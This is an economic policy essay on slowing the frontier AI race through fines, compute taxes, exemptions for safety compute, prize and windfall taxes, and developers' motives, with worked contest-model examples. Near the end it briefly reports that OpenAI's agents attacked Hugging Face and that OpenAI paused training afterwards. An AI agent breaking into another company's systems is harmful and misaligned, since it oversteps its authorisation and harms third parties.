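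If the risk is 30%, an unsafe player facing a safe one expects about 85 points. A fine of at least 26 points would sustain safe work by both players, as long as each expected the other to work safely. The fine would have to exceed 42 points to make safe work the better choice whatever the other player did. Falling behind also pushed players towards unsafe work, so a fine large enough for two level rivals may be too small for one that is losing.

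### Fines when the developer sells to competing firms

Most people use a frontier model through another company's product, which raises the question of who should pay the fine. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single developer that sells its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The chatbot cuts each agency's costs but sometimes gives bad advice, which hurts the agency's reputation. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for more safety training. The developer's training helps every agency, while an agency's training helps only that agency.

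Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits, because a safer chatbot also takes customers from rivals. The developer may spend too little, because it earns money from safety only through the fees it negotiates and so collects only part of what its safety work saves the agencies.

Tsoy compares several policies:

- **An audit** that sets a minimum level of safety raises total spending on safety if the minimum is above the level that the market already provides, and otherwise changes nothing. The agencies may cut their own spending when an audit makes the developer spend more, but total safety doesn't fall. If the minimum is too strict, the agencies may give up the chatbot or the developer may leave the market.
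- **A fine** for each accident makes safety training more worthwhile, but it lowers profits and may slow adoption.
- **A subsidy** for safety training raises both safety and profits, but the government has to pay for it. It could recover some of the money by taxing the firms that benefit.

Suppose the accident rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of safety training, and the agencies do some of the training themselves. A fine that doubled the cost of an accident would lead them to buy about 59% more training, which would cut the accident rate by about 21%. A subsidy covering half the cost of training would have the same effect on safety.

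A token tax, by contrast, would lower spending on safety in this model. The tax makes the chatbot more expensive to run, so the agencies use it less, and each dollar of safety training prevents fewer accidents. Lower use would reduce accidents, but each use would be more dangerous.

A safety rule can make an AI product less safe if it applies to the wrong firm. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) models a developer that builds a general model and a specialist company that adapts it, each adding some safety. Suppose they would reach a safety level of 10 without any rule, and the government fines the specialist if the product falls below 9. The developer does less because it knows the specialist will make up any shortfall to 9. The specialist stops at 9, so the product is less safe than it would be without the rule. Tsoy doesn't find this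 effect, and attributes the difference to how the two models treat costs, competition and bargaining. In both models, a minimum for the developer alone doesn't lower total safety as long as the developer stays in the market.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk and assumes perfect enforcement, which seriously limits how well the model applies to frontier developers. A fine after a $100 trillion disaster would deter little, because a developer worth $1.5 trillion could pay for only a small part of the damage. The fine would have to come before a disaster, when an inspector found the developer's safety too low.

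### Exempting safety compute

A third option is to tax compute but exempt compute used for safety. In the brick town, this would mean taxing clay for bricks but not clay for filters. In Jensen and colleagues' model, this tax raises safety whenever θ is above zero, because it raises the cost of performance but not of safety. The table compares this tax with the other options for the two developers from the earlier example.

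| Policy | Chance of disaster if θ = 1.5 | Chance of disaster if θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 19% |
| Tax that doubles the price of all compute | 17.5% | 21% |
| Same tax, with safety compute exempt | 15% | 17% |
| Fine large enough to hold each developer to a 95% chance of no disaster | 10% | 10% |

The exemption greatly lowers the tax needed to match the fine. At θ = 1.5, a tax with the exemption would have to make performance compute about 5.4 times as expensive, compared with 160 times for a tax on all compute. At θ = 0.5, it would still have to make performance compute about 75 times as expensive, so even this tax works well only if better performance makes safety much harder.

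The fine does best and also leaves the developers better off. At θ = 1.5, each developer's expected gain after paying for compute is 15% higher than with no policy, because the fine forces its rival to be careful too. But the fine does so well because the regulator in this calculation can observe s, and no real inspector can tell a developer with a 95% chance of avoiding disaster from one with a 90% chance. Inspectors can count chips and, with more effort, find out what they are used for. The exempting tax therefore requires less information than the fine, but more than a tax on all compute.

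Taxing safety compute and capability compute differently requires a way to tell them apart. Both run on the same chips and often involve the same kind of calculation. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers is a standard safety method, but, according to earlier research that Canale cites, it also made larger models better at general tasks. Searching for a model's weak points can be safety work or product development, depending on whether the developer fixes them to prevent harm or to please customers. Developers would also have a reason to label as much compute as possible as safety, just as companies label ordinary spending as research when the government gives tax breaks for it.

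The exemption would still work better than a tax on all compute if developers falsely labelled some of their performance compute as safety work. If θ is 1.5 and they mislabel half of it, the chance of a disaster is 16.4%, compared with 15% with honest labels and 17.5% under a tax on all compute. The exemption loses its advantage only if they mislabel about three-quarters. At θ = 0.5, it works better however much they mislabel, because a tax on all compute does harm.

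Research that advances both safety and capability is a harder problem. It would be exempt and would also help a developer win, so developers would move compute into it from both pure safety work and pure capability work. Jensen and colleagues' model can't capture this because it treats every unit of compute as one or the other. In a related result, Gan (2026) finds in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that fixing the safety share before anyone knows how well safety research will work does little harm unless that research also advances capability.

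Gan's paper also bears on what the tax should cover besides capability research. A developer can free up compute for safety by doing less capability research or by serving fewer customers. Which option gives up less value depends on how much customers would gain from the finished AI. In Gan's main case, taking the compute from customers, and more of it early on, cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point. A tax that exempts safety compute might therefore make AI safer without slowing research much, provided that developers moved compute from customers to safety instead of buying less.

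Some proposals would set the safety share directly. The AI Futures Project wants minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. In the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks developers to give safety 25% of their compute by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. This would be about four times Anthropic's 6%, if both figures count research compute. The 25% comes from an analogy with nuclear plants, where safety often takes 20–30% of capital costs, so it is a starting point for bargaining, not an estimate of how much safety AI needs. Like an exemption, a required share depends on sorting compute by use.

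Transparency, which the AI Futures proposal mentions, could make that sorting easier. If developers had to publish the results of any work they wanted to count as safety, a developer that passed off capability research as safety work would give its rivals the same advance. Some safety results would be dangerous to publish, such as a new way around a model's safeguards, so developers would have to give those to an auditor instead.

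## Taxing the prize or taxing the effort

A compute tax makes racing more expensive, and a fine makes careless racing more expensive. A government could instead reduce the value of winning. Economists can compare these options using a lottery contest, a model in which each competitor's chance of winning is its share of total spending.

Suppose the three kiln owners are all researching a better brick, and one of them will get a patent worth $90 million. Nobody gets their research money back. If one owner spends $20 million and the three together spend $60 million, that owner has a one-in-three chance of getting the patent.

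Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, gives a formula for what each competitor does when all of them are doing the best they can for themselves:

effort = ε(n − 1)V / (n²c)

Here n is the number of competitors, V is the prize, c is the cost of a unit of effort, and ε measures how strongly effort affects the odds. In the plain lottery, ε is 1, so three owners competing for a $90 million prize each spend $20 million. At that point, one more dollar of research raises an owner's chance of winning by one in 90 million, which is worth exactly a dollar. Each owner wins $30 million on average, for an average gain of $10 million after research spending. If each spent $1 million instead, their chances would be the same and each would gain $29 million on average.

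### Three taxes on the same race

Suppose the town takes half the prize from whoever wins it. The owners are now competing for $45 million, so each spends $10 million.

A 100% tax on research has the same effect on research. Each dollar of research now costs an owner two dollars, so each owner does $10 million of research and pays another $10 million in tax.

The town could also levy an ordinary profit tax of 50%. The owners deduct their research costs, and the town refunds half of the losers' losses. Each owner still spends $20 million, because the last dollar of research brings in a dollar on average and the tax halves both the cost and the return. A 90% tax would not reduce their spending either.

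| Tax | Research by each owner | Tax revenue | Average gain of each owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Half the prize | $10 million | $45 million | $5 million |
| 100% on research | $10 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| 50% on profit, costs deductible, losses refunded | $20 million | $15 million | $5 million |

In this model, a heavy tax on AI profits does nothing to slow AI unless it limits what firms can deduct, although people who want to slow AI often assume it would help.

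The table also shows that the tax on research costs the owners nothing. Each still spends $20 million in total, but half of it now goes to the town. *Taxation of Rent-Seeking Activities* (Glazer and Konrad, 1997) studies taxes on rent-seeking, which is spending to win a favour such as a monopoly licence. It examines when such taxes don't reduce effort, and when they raise revenue without lowering firms' profits. The brick town's profit tax is an example of the first case, and its research tax is an example of the second.

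Glazer and Konrad also considered contests in which the highest spender always wins. Three equal owners then compete so hard that, on average, they spend $90 million between them and gain nothing. With a 100% tax on research, they would on average spend $45 million on research and $45 million on the tax, and still gain nothing.

If AI developers are in a contest like this, they have little reason to oppose a tax on effort that applies equally to all of them, because it would reduce the spending that only cancels out their rivals' spending. A developer would have good reason to oppose the tax if its rivals escaped it.

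### Where the lottery is too simple

Research usually does more than decide who wins. In a more general version of the contest, Corchón lets the prize grow with the competitors' combined effort. Suppose the patent is worth $45 million plus 50 cents for every dollar the owners spend on research. Each again spends $20 million, for a prize of $75 million. A tax that takes half the prize, or a 100% tax on research, now cuts each owner's research by two-thirds, to $6.7 million, because less research also means a smaller prize. The deductible profit tax still doesn't change research spending.

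Corchón observes that a planner would stop many contests that produce nothing useful, such as a fight over monopoly rights, but might subsidise research contests. Frontier AI has something of both, since some of the spending that looks like waste between rivals builds things customers want. The case for slowing it therefore has to rest on the danger of speed.

In Jensen and colleagues' model of safety and performance, taking half the prize also has the same effect as doubling the cost of effort, if a disaster costs developers only the prize. Jensen and colleagues don't discuss a tax on the prize, but this follows from the developers' payoffs in their model. With a smaller prize, a developer has less to lose in a disaster, so it buys less safety as well as less performance. A tax on the prize therefore makes a disaster less likely only when a tax on all compute would, which is when better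 performance makes safety much harder.

The main practical advantage of taxing the prize is that it covers every kind of effort. Suppose the owners always spend half their budgets on clay for experiments and half on chemists. A 100% tax on clay alone would lower their research by about 29%, because they would buy half as much clay and hire the same number of chemists. A 50% tax on the prize would lower their research by 50%, however they do the work. Inspectors wouldn't need to count chips, and a developer couldn't escape the tax by hiring better researchers or by calling its training runs safety work.

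### When losers get no refund

The profit tax left research unchanged only because the town refunded half of the losers' losses. Real tax offices usually let a company deduct a loss from later profits instead of refunding part of it, but a losing kiln may never make those profits.

If losers get no relief, the 50% profit tax cuts each owner's research from $20 million to $13.8 million and raises about $38 million for the town. Research falls because the winner pays tax on its gain, but an owner can deduct its research spending only if it wins. If losers could use the deduction, but so late that it was worth half as much, each owner would spend $16.4 million. Poor loss relief therefore makes a profit tax work partly like a tax on the prize.

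Relief also differs between firms. In *Some implications of corporate taxation for rent-seeking activity*, Katz and Rosenberg (2000) found that corporate taxes tend to reduce rent-seeking significantly and favour established firms over both new firms and firms with no profits. They found that the tax rules may keep new companies out of the contest completely.

The lottery can produce the same result. Suppose two of the three kilns belong to companies with plenty of other profits, so they can deduct a failed research programme at once, while the third belongs to a newcomer with no other income. Under a 50% profit tax, the two established companies spend $22.5 million each and the newcomer does no research. Against $45 million of rival spending, the newcomer's first dollar would buy a chance worth only a dollar after tax, and each further dollar would buy less. The tax slows the race by cutting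 total spending from $60 million to $45 million, but only because it removes a competitor, and each remaining company spends more than before.

Google and Meta resemble the established kilns because they can deduct AI spending from their advertising profits. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to the newcomer. A steep profit tax would hold back OpenAI and Anthropic and might speed up Google and Meta.

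### What American tax law does now

The United States taxes corporate profits at 21%. The tax law President Trump signed in July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of domestic research in the year they pay for it, and the full cost of chips and other equipment in the year they put them to use. Neither rule expires. Companies must still deduct the cost of foreign research over 15 years and the cost of most commercial buildings over 39.

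For a profitable developer, this is close to the brick town's deductible profit tax. A $40,000 chip immediately saves it $8,400 in tax, and the government then takes 21% of what the chip earns. If the rate rose to 35%, a developer with full deductions would have much the same reason to buy the chip. A separate research credit refunds part of many companies' research spending, and firms that borrow to buy equipment can usually deduct the interest. For some developers, the tax system as a whole probably subsidizes racing slightly.

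Between 2022 and 2024, companies had to deduct the cost of domestic research over five years. At a 10% discount rate, that made a dollar of deductions worth about 80 cents. If the brick town had a 21% profit tax and the same rule, each owner would spend $19 million rather than $20 million, so bringing back the rule would do little to slow a race.

Loss-making developers get worse treatment. They can carry losses forward indefinitely, but the losses earn no interest and can offset no more than 80% of the profit in any later year. A $10 billion loss would save a company $2.1 billion in tax if it could deduct the loss today. If it has to wait seven years, the saving is worth about $1.1 billion at a 10% discount rate, and a company that never makes a profit saves nothing.

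Even so, the current 21% tax has only a modest effect on speed. If losers got no relief, each of the three owners would spend $17.9 million, about a tenth less than without the tax. If only the newcomer lacked relief, it would spend $15.7 million and its two rivals $20.8 million each. Total spending would barely fall, but the newcomer's chance of winning would drop from 33% to 27%.

Congress could make this tax discourage frontier training by disallowing the deduction for frontier training costs. A company that pays 21% on its winnings and can't deduct its training costs has the same incentive to train as one that pays a 27% tax on training. In the brick town, each owner's research spending would fall to $15.8 million. The tax office would then need to separate frontier training from safety work and from running existing models, which is the same problem that an exemption for safety compute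 creates.

### A race that one team enters

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, recommend taxing AI on the strength of a contest with rather different rules. A team's chance of winning is

a × own spending / (b + total spending)

where a is the best chance that its technology allows and b measures how hard the problem is. Because of b, a team can spend heavily with no rivals and still find nothing.

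The teams in Naudé and Dimitri's model maximize their chance of winning, as long as they don't expect to lose money. Suppose the prize is $100 billion, b is $10 billion and the strongest team's best possible chance is 50%. That team spends $40 billion, which gives it a 40% chance of winning and an expected profit of zero. A weaker team, with a best possible chance of 40%, stays out because it could not break even against that much spending. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that only the most competitive teams will take part.

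The tax falls on the winning team, at a rate that depends on how dangerous its AI turns out to be. It could reach 100% for the worst. If the strongest team expects to pay half the prize in tax, it spends $15 billion, and its chance of success falls from 40% to 30%. At a rate of 80% it gives up. (The figures are an illustration, not theirs.)

Spending falls so sharply because the team's costs already equalled its expected winnings and because it can't deduct those costs. With full deduction and refunds, the same tax would have no effect, since a team that expects no profit expects to pay no profit tax. Naudé and Dimitri's recommendation therefore supports a tax on the prize, but not a higher rate of ordinary corporate tax.

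Their other recommendations fit less well with the tax. They suggest that governments offer a second prize for useful results that fall short of the dominant AI, partly to raise the amount a team must invest to compete. In the example, a second prize of $20 billion, which the team would have up to a 50% chance of winning, would raise its spending from $40 billion to $50 billion. It would also raise the chance that somebody builds the dominant AI to about 42%. Naudé and Dimitri note that a tax works like a negative second prize in their equations, so the two policies have opposite effects on spending. A second prize makes sense if the government wants a better-funded effort that it can steer, which is also why they favour public procurement.

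The mix of motives also matters. If the strongest team in the example wanted profit rather than victory, it would spend only $8 billion, and the weaker team would then find it worthwhile to enter and spend $22 billion.

Setting the rate by danger is appealing, but it requires judging the AI after it is built. If the AI has caused a catastrophe by then, there may be no authority left to collect the 100% tax. The tax can still deter a team beforehand, but only through the team's fear of paying a high rate on an AI that turns out badly without causing a catastrophe.

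### Taxing the winner in Gan's model

Gan never mentions a tax, but one of the paper's sensitivity tests amounts to a tax on the prize. In the main case, the prize is half of the labs' combined value. The test cuts that share to a quarter and leaves the rest of each lab's value unchanged, which is equivalent to taxing the prize at two-thirds. For example, if a losing lab would be worth $500 billion and the winner $2 trillion, the prize is the $1.5 trillion difference, and the tax would take $1 trillion of it.

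The labs respond by cutting capability research from 50% of their compute to 8.4%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%, and by Gan's formula for arrival dates the takeoff period lengthens from 18 months to about 29. The best common rule that delays the labs by at most 12 months does only slightly better, leaving a 47% chance of catastrophe.

The change in the racing condition explains why. At 50% research, a lab accepts a month's delay only if the month cuts the total hazard by at least 8.3%. The contest contributes 7.5 points of that threshold, and discounting and the hazard externality contribute 0.75. The tax halves the contest's contribution, which lowers the threshold to 4.5%. Taxing away the entire prize would remove the contest but not the hazard externality, and would leave a 12% chance of catastrophe.

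The tax has less effect when the danger is lower. In Gan's case with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a lab's threshold for accepting a month's delay is 1.7%, and the same tax would lower it only to about 1.2%. When Gan raised the prize to three-quarters of the labs' combined value, research rose to its 95% limit and the chance of catastrophe rose to 81%. A government could unintentionally have this effect by promising the winner a huge defence contract.

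A flat tax on the labs' total value doesn't change how they race in this model, because winning still makes a lab four times as valuable as losing. If the government took two-thirds of every lab's value, a loser would keep $167 billion and the winner $667 billion. Gan's labs also have no costs to deduct. Their compute grows at a fixed rate and they decide only how to use it, so the model can't show whether a flat tax would leave them with less money for chips.

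A tax on the prize therefore needs a threshold near what a losing lab would be worth. The table applies a two-thirds tax on value above different thresholds to the same labs. (These figures follow from the racing condition, but are not in the paper.)

| Value at which the tax starts | What the winner keeps | What a loser keeps | Hazard cut that a lab requires for a month's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
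| No tax | $2 trillion | $500 billion | 8.3% |
| $1.25 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $500 billion | 6.8% |
| $500 billion | $1 trillion | $500 billion | 4.5% |
| $250 billion | $833 billion | $333 billion | 5.8% |
| $0 | $667 billion | $167 billion | 8.3% |

The lower thresholds raise more money but slow the race less, because they also tax the losers, which makes losing worse. A treasury that wanted revenue would therefore prefer a lower threshold than a regulator that wanted to slow the race.

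The labs themselves might want this tax. In Gan's main case, it raises their chance of surviving from 25% to 51%, and each lab's expected value, after tax and the longer wait, rises by about a third. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 25%, the tax leaves them worse off, because survival can't improve enough to make up for the lost money.

### Windfall clauses and windfall taxes

Economists usually recommend taxes on windfall profits because they expect such taxes to leave behaviour unchanged. If a company owns the only clay pit and the price of clay doubles, taxing the extra profit takes money from the owner without reducing the supply of clay. Such a tax is therefore not corrective in an ordinary market. But in a race, developers are competing for the windfall, so a tax on it can be corrective if they expect the tax, can't fully deduct their costs against it, and keep more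 if they lose than they would under a flat tax.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a private version in 2020. Under their windfall clause, AI developers would promise to give away a share of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The aim was to spread the benefits of AI widely. A firm that thinks such profits unlikely gives up little by signing and might gain goodwill. For the same reason, the clause does little to slow a race unless the firms expect such profits and are racing for them.

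Whether firms would sign a windfall clause depends on how dangerous the race is. In 2021, Paolo Bova, Jonas Emanuel Müller and Benjamin Harack added such a clause to a model of an AI race and found that firms gain from joining in a wide range of cases, and join more often when the race is more dangerous. Gan's numbers are consistent with this, since labs are better off losing most of the prize when the risk is 75% but worse off when it is 25%. In both analyses the gain depends on the other firms signing too, because a lab that signed alone would give up most of its prize while its rivals kept racing for theirs.

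Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* is the closest of the recent public proposals to a tax on the winner. It is meant to protect government revenue if AI moves income from workers to a few very profitable companies, and it does not address racing. The most profitable companies would pay a higher rate than everyone else. In one example, OpenAI earns $100 billion a year and pays 30% or more, compared with 20% for a small business.

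The higher top rate could slow a race, because the winner pays tax on its gains at 30% while losers deduct their costs at 20%. But a ten-point gap has only a small effect. In the brick town, with refunds for losers, it would cut each owner's research spending from $20 million to $18.8 million.

A winner would also have ways to avoid the tax. Windfall Trust expects companies to split into smaller legal entities to stay out of the top bracket, and cites estimates that about 40% of global corporate profits already move to low-tax countries. If the winning kiln owner could move 40% of the prize where the town couldn't tax it, a 50% tax would collect only 30% of the prize, and each owner would spend $14 million rather than $10 million.

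Senator Sanders's plan would take half the stock of large AI companies, including those that lose the race, so it is not a tax on the winner alone. In Gan's model it would not slow the race. In the lottery, its effect depends on where the research money comes from. When an owner spends money the company already has, the state bears half the cost and gets half the prize, so each owner still spends $20 million. When an owner has to sell new shares and the state takes half of those too, the investors pay the whole cost for half the return, and research spending falls to $10 million. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside money far more than Google does, so the plan would slow them more.

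### Whether developers would believe it

A tax on a future prize slows a race only if the racers expect to pay it. Suppose Congress passes a two-thirds tax on the winner, but developers think there is only a 30% chance that the government will collect it. They then expect to lose 20% of the prize. In the brick town, each owner would spend $16 million, compared with $6.7 million if the tax were certain. In Gan's model, a lab would accept a month's delay only if it cut the hazard by at least 7.4%, compared with 8.3% under no tax and 4.5% under a certain tax.

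Developers have good reasons to doubt that the tax will be collected. Congress can repeal it before the race ends, and the company that wins will have more money for lobbying than any other. Developers have even more reason to doubt an international tax. Windfall Trust bases its proposal on the global tax reform of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The United States has blocked one half of that reform, and the other half, a minimum rate of 15%, is going ahead without covering American multinationals. Windfall Trust presents the proposal as a long-term strategy and says that global coordination takes years, but the takeoff period in Gan's main case lasts 18 months.

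Developers may also be accounting for some of the tax already. If one company became rich enough to dominate the economy, voters would probably demand a large share whatever the law said beforehand. Investors who expect this have already lowered their estimate of the prize, though nobody knows by how much. Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion, while it still makes an operating loss, doesn't suggest that its investors expect to lose most of the gains.

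Economists normally prefer a windfall tax to be a surprise, because people can't change their behaviour to avoid a tax they didn't expect. If Congress announced the tax after a developer had won, it would raise money but have no effect on the race. To slow the race, Congress would have to announce the tax early, make it hard to repeal, and convince investors that the winner couldn't avoid it by moving the money.

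A government could make the promise firmer by taking its claim in advance. Each developer might give it warrants, which are options to buy shares at a fixed price, entitling it to two-thirds of any value above $500 billion. Investors would see the claim in the company's accounts from the first day and pay less for its shares. Giving up the claim later would be harder than repealing a tax, because the government would be handing a private company public property already worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It could still do so, and a winner with an AI more capable than any human scientist might be in a strong position to ask for the warrants back.

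A tax on effort doesn't depend on developers believing that a future tax will be collected, because they pay it while they race. It can start small and affect their behavior in the same month. But it covers only the effort that officials can measure. A government might therefore reasonably combine a tax on compute now with a claim on the winner's gains later, though neither would take away the part of the prize that isn't money.

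## Developers who care about more than profit

A tax on the prize for winning the AI race can take only the part of the prize that is money. A developer may also want credit for the breakthrough, or fear that a careless rival would cause a disaster while pursuing it, and the tax doesn't reduce either motive.

A developer is price-insensitive if its effort changes little when a tax changes its costs or financial rewards. Costs and rewards need separate treatment because a developer can ignore a tax on its winnings but still react strongly to a tax on its research.

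### Mission, prestige and national power

Some developers believe the world will be safer if they build powerful AI before somebody more careless does. Lawfare quotes Anthropic describing its own work as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused companies should be at the frontier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. He wants Anthropic to set an example that rivals have to copy, for instance because recruits who turn rivals down tell them which safety practice drew them to Anthropic. But he concedes that the example works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A company with this aim has a reason to lead even when leading isn't profitable.

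The same motive can slow a company down. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that, just before ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic delayed its first version of Claude by about six months, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to start a race. He thought the delay had real commercial consequences.

Developers who seek prestige want to be the ones who built the technology. This motive probably matters to people who expect to be remembered for building the first machine that can do whatever a person can, but it leaves little trace in accounts or filings, and nobody has measured it. The teams in Naudé and Dimitri's contest care more about winning than about profit, so they behave as prestige-seekers would.

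Strategic stakes are what winning means for national power, including the fear that a rival will win. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, President Trump rejected a slowdown because it would let China catch up, and added that "whoever wins AI, wins". Companies make similar arguments. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a 12- to 24-month lead over China, and that this would be enormously valuable by 2028.

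Developers' motives also affect how much racing a corrective tax should discourage. When one developer gains prestige, others mostly lose it, so effort to win prestige is nearly all business stealing. Effort to advance a developer's mission may benefit everybody if that developer really is the safest, but three developers can't all be the safest. National power is harder to classify because America's gain over China is largely China's loss for the world as a whole, but an American government setting the tax would count it as a gain.

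### When half the prize is not money

In the earlier contest, three kiln owners competed for a patent worth $90 million and spent $20 million each. Suppose each also values the honour of winning at $90 million. Winning is then worth $180 million to each, so each spends $40 million.

| Tax | Research by each owner | Tax revenue | Average money gain of each owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | $0 | −$10 million |
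| Half the money prize | $30 million | $45 million | −$15 million |
| The whole money prize | $20 million | $90 million | −$20 million |
| 100% on research | $20 million | $60 million | −$10 million |
| 50% on profit, costs deductible, losses refunded | $60 million | −$45 million | −$15 million |

A tax that takes half the money prize cuts research by only a quarter, because it doesn't reduce the honour. A 100% tax on research spending still cuts research by half, because each dollar of research then costs two dollars, whatever the owner hopes to get from it. A tax on the prize would have to take all $90 million to cut research by half.

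The profit tax left research unchanged when the owners cared only about money, but it speeds up the race when they also care about honour. It halves the cost of research without taxing the honour, so honour becomes cheaper to pursue. The town pays out more in refunds than it collects. At the American rate of 21%, with full and immediate refunds, each owner would spend about $45 million on research rather than $40 million. The effect depends on a developer having other profits to deduct the research from, so it is more likely at Google than at OpenAI.

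Fear of a rival works like honour, because an owner's effort depends on how much better winning is than losing. Suppose an owner gets no honour from winning but expects to suffer $90 million of harm if anybody else wins. Each owner again spends $40 million and ends up, on average, $70 million worse off than if nobody had raced. Nobody quits, because quitting would mean losing $90 million for certain.

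Fear that one's country will lose drives less racing than an equally strong fear of losing oneself. Suppose two of the owners live in the town and want it to have the honour, whichever of them wins, while the third lives in a rival town and wants the honour for himself. The two still compete with each other for the $90 million in money. Each of them spends about $29 million, while the outsider spends $44 million. An American developer that dreads a Chinese victory should likewise be partly content if another American developer wins. Fear of China may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic want America to move fast, but it is a poor explanation of why they race each other.

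### A developer that spends everything it has

The extreme case is a developer that doesn't weigh returns at all. Suppose a kiln owner has $40 million and will spend all of it on research whatever the patent is worth. A tax on the prize doesn't change how much research he does. A 100% tax on research halves what his money buys, so he does $20 million of research and pays $20 million in tax. He responds to the cost of research exactly as much as owners who weigh returns.

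His funders could undo this. If they gave him another $40 million to cover the tax, he would do as much research as before and the town would collect $40 million. If they gave him only $20 million more, he would have $60 million and do $30 million of research. So how much the tax slows him depends more on his funders' attitude to money than on his own. Because investors want a return, a tax on the prize can slow him by making them less willing to fund him. A donor who believes in the mission, or a government that fears a rival, might refill the budget without much thought about returns.

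The tax may also reduce safety work. Suppose the owner splits his $40 million into $36 million for research on the new brick and $4 million for filters. If he keeps the same proportions under a 100% tax on both, his $40 million buys $18 million of research and $2 million of filters. If he cares most about being first, he might drop the filters and do $20 million of research. If he cares most about safety, he might keep all the filters, which now cost him $8 million, and do $16 million of research.

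Exempting the filters from the tax helps here too. A dollar cut from filters would then buy only 50 cents of research, so the owner in a hurry would have less reason to drop them. A developer willing to sacrifice anything for speed would probably still drop them unless a rule set a minimum.

### Evidence that developers would ignore a tax

In September 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI expected to use up $115 billion in cash through 2029. Losses and compute commitments on this scale don't show that the company is indifferent to returns, because early losses are normal in any race. Even when money is the only prize, each kiln owner spends $20 million before earning anything, and two of the three never get it back. Losses would be evidence that developers want more than money only if the developers expected to lose money on average, counting the chance of winning, as the owners in the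 table do. The people who bought Anthropic's shares at a $1.5 trillion valuation clearly don't expect that. Spending plans also date from before any tax, so they can't show what the companies would do under one, though the contracts behind them suggest that the response would be slow.

Developers' own statements seem at first to support this. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. The letter describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, cites experts who think that a company slowing alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, blames commercial incentives for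 a race to the bottom and argues that not building AI could put it in the hands of authoritarian powers. He unilaterally committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, but left limits on the speed of progress to agreement among companies and governments.

These statements are good evidence that no developer wants to slow down alone, but weak evidence that developers would ignore a tax on all of them. The kiln owners who want only money also race because the others do, and an owner with no rivals would spend almost nothing on getting ahead. A tax that raises everybody's costs slows everybody at once, which is what the signers say they need. A tax would also avoid the legal risk of a private agreement to slow down, which Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns courts could treat as competitors conspiring to restrict output.

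We can't infer motives from the statements either. Bueno de Mesquita says in Harris School of Public Policy (2026), an account of his model with Dziuda and Polborn, that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A company that cared only about profit could therefore sign the same letter. Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording. The signers are also mostly staff, who don't set budgets, and they are a small minority. A tally in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, based on rough LinkedIn headcounts, puts them at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's.

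Sceptics think financial motives are enough to explain Amodei's call for a slower race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he made that call, and was preparing to sell shares on the strength of a $30 trillion potential market. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists a marketing ploy ahead of the share listing as one reading of Amodei's essay, though he takes Amodei's worries at face value. If the sceptics are right, a tax is more likely to work, because a company that talks about humanity but acts for profit will respond to financial incentives.

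The training pauses of 2026 are stronger evidence than the statements, because they required a sacrifice. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some of its training and its work on the next-generation Astra model, according to Holland & Knight. Altman said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, Axios reports. A safety failure caused the pause, without any price increase, so danger can make a developer stop in the middle of a race when money hasn't.

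Higher costs might also make a developer pause. No government has doubled the price of compute overnight, so nobody has seen how OpenAI would respond. The pauses may also have been good business. A company whose software has just broken into another company faces lawsuits, regulators and nervous customers, and pausing training for a few weeks may be a cheap way to reassure the regulators and customers.

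### Evidence that they would respond

Most frontier developers depend on investors who want a return. xAI raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. In September, Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing for market dominance before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic has since listed, and its shareholders can sell if a tax makes its prospects look worse.

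But investors are paying for speed, and a tax has to be large to change their minds. A permanent tax of $10 billion a year, discounted at 10% a year, costs the company's owners about $100 billion today. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is about 7% of its value, less than a technology share can lose in a bad week. Most investors would probably go on funding the company despite this loss. The tax would have a larger effect on a company that was already struggling to raise money.

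Chip prices also suggest that buyers care about cost. By the formula behind Barnett's rule, a seller's markup equals its price divided by the elasticity of demand. If Nvidia's markup is roughly 75% of its price, in line with its gross margin, the elasticity is 1/0.75, or about 1.3, so a 10% price rise would cut its chip sales by about 12%. If buyers were as indifferent to cost as people sometimes suppose, Nvidia could raise its prices much further and lose few sales.

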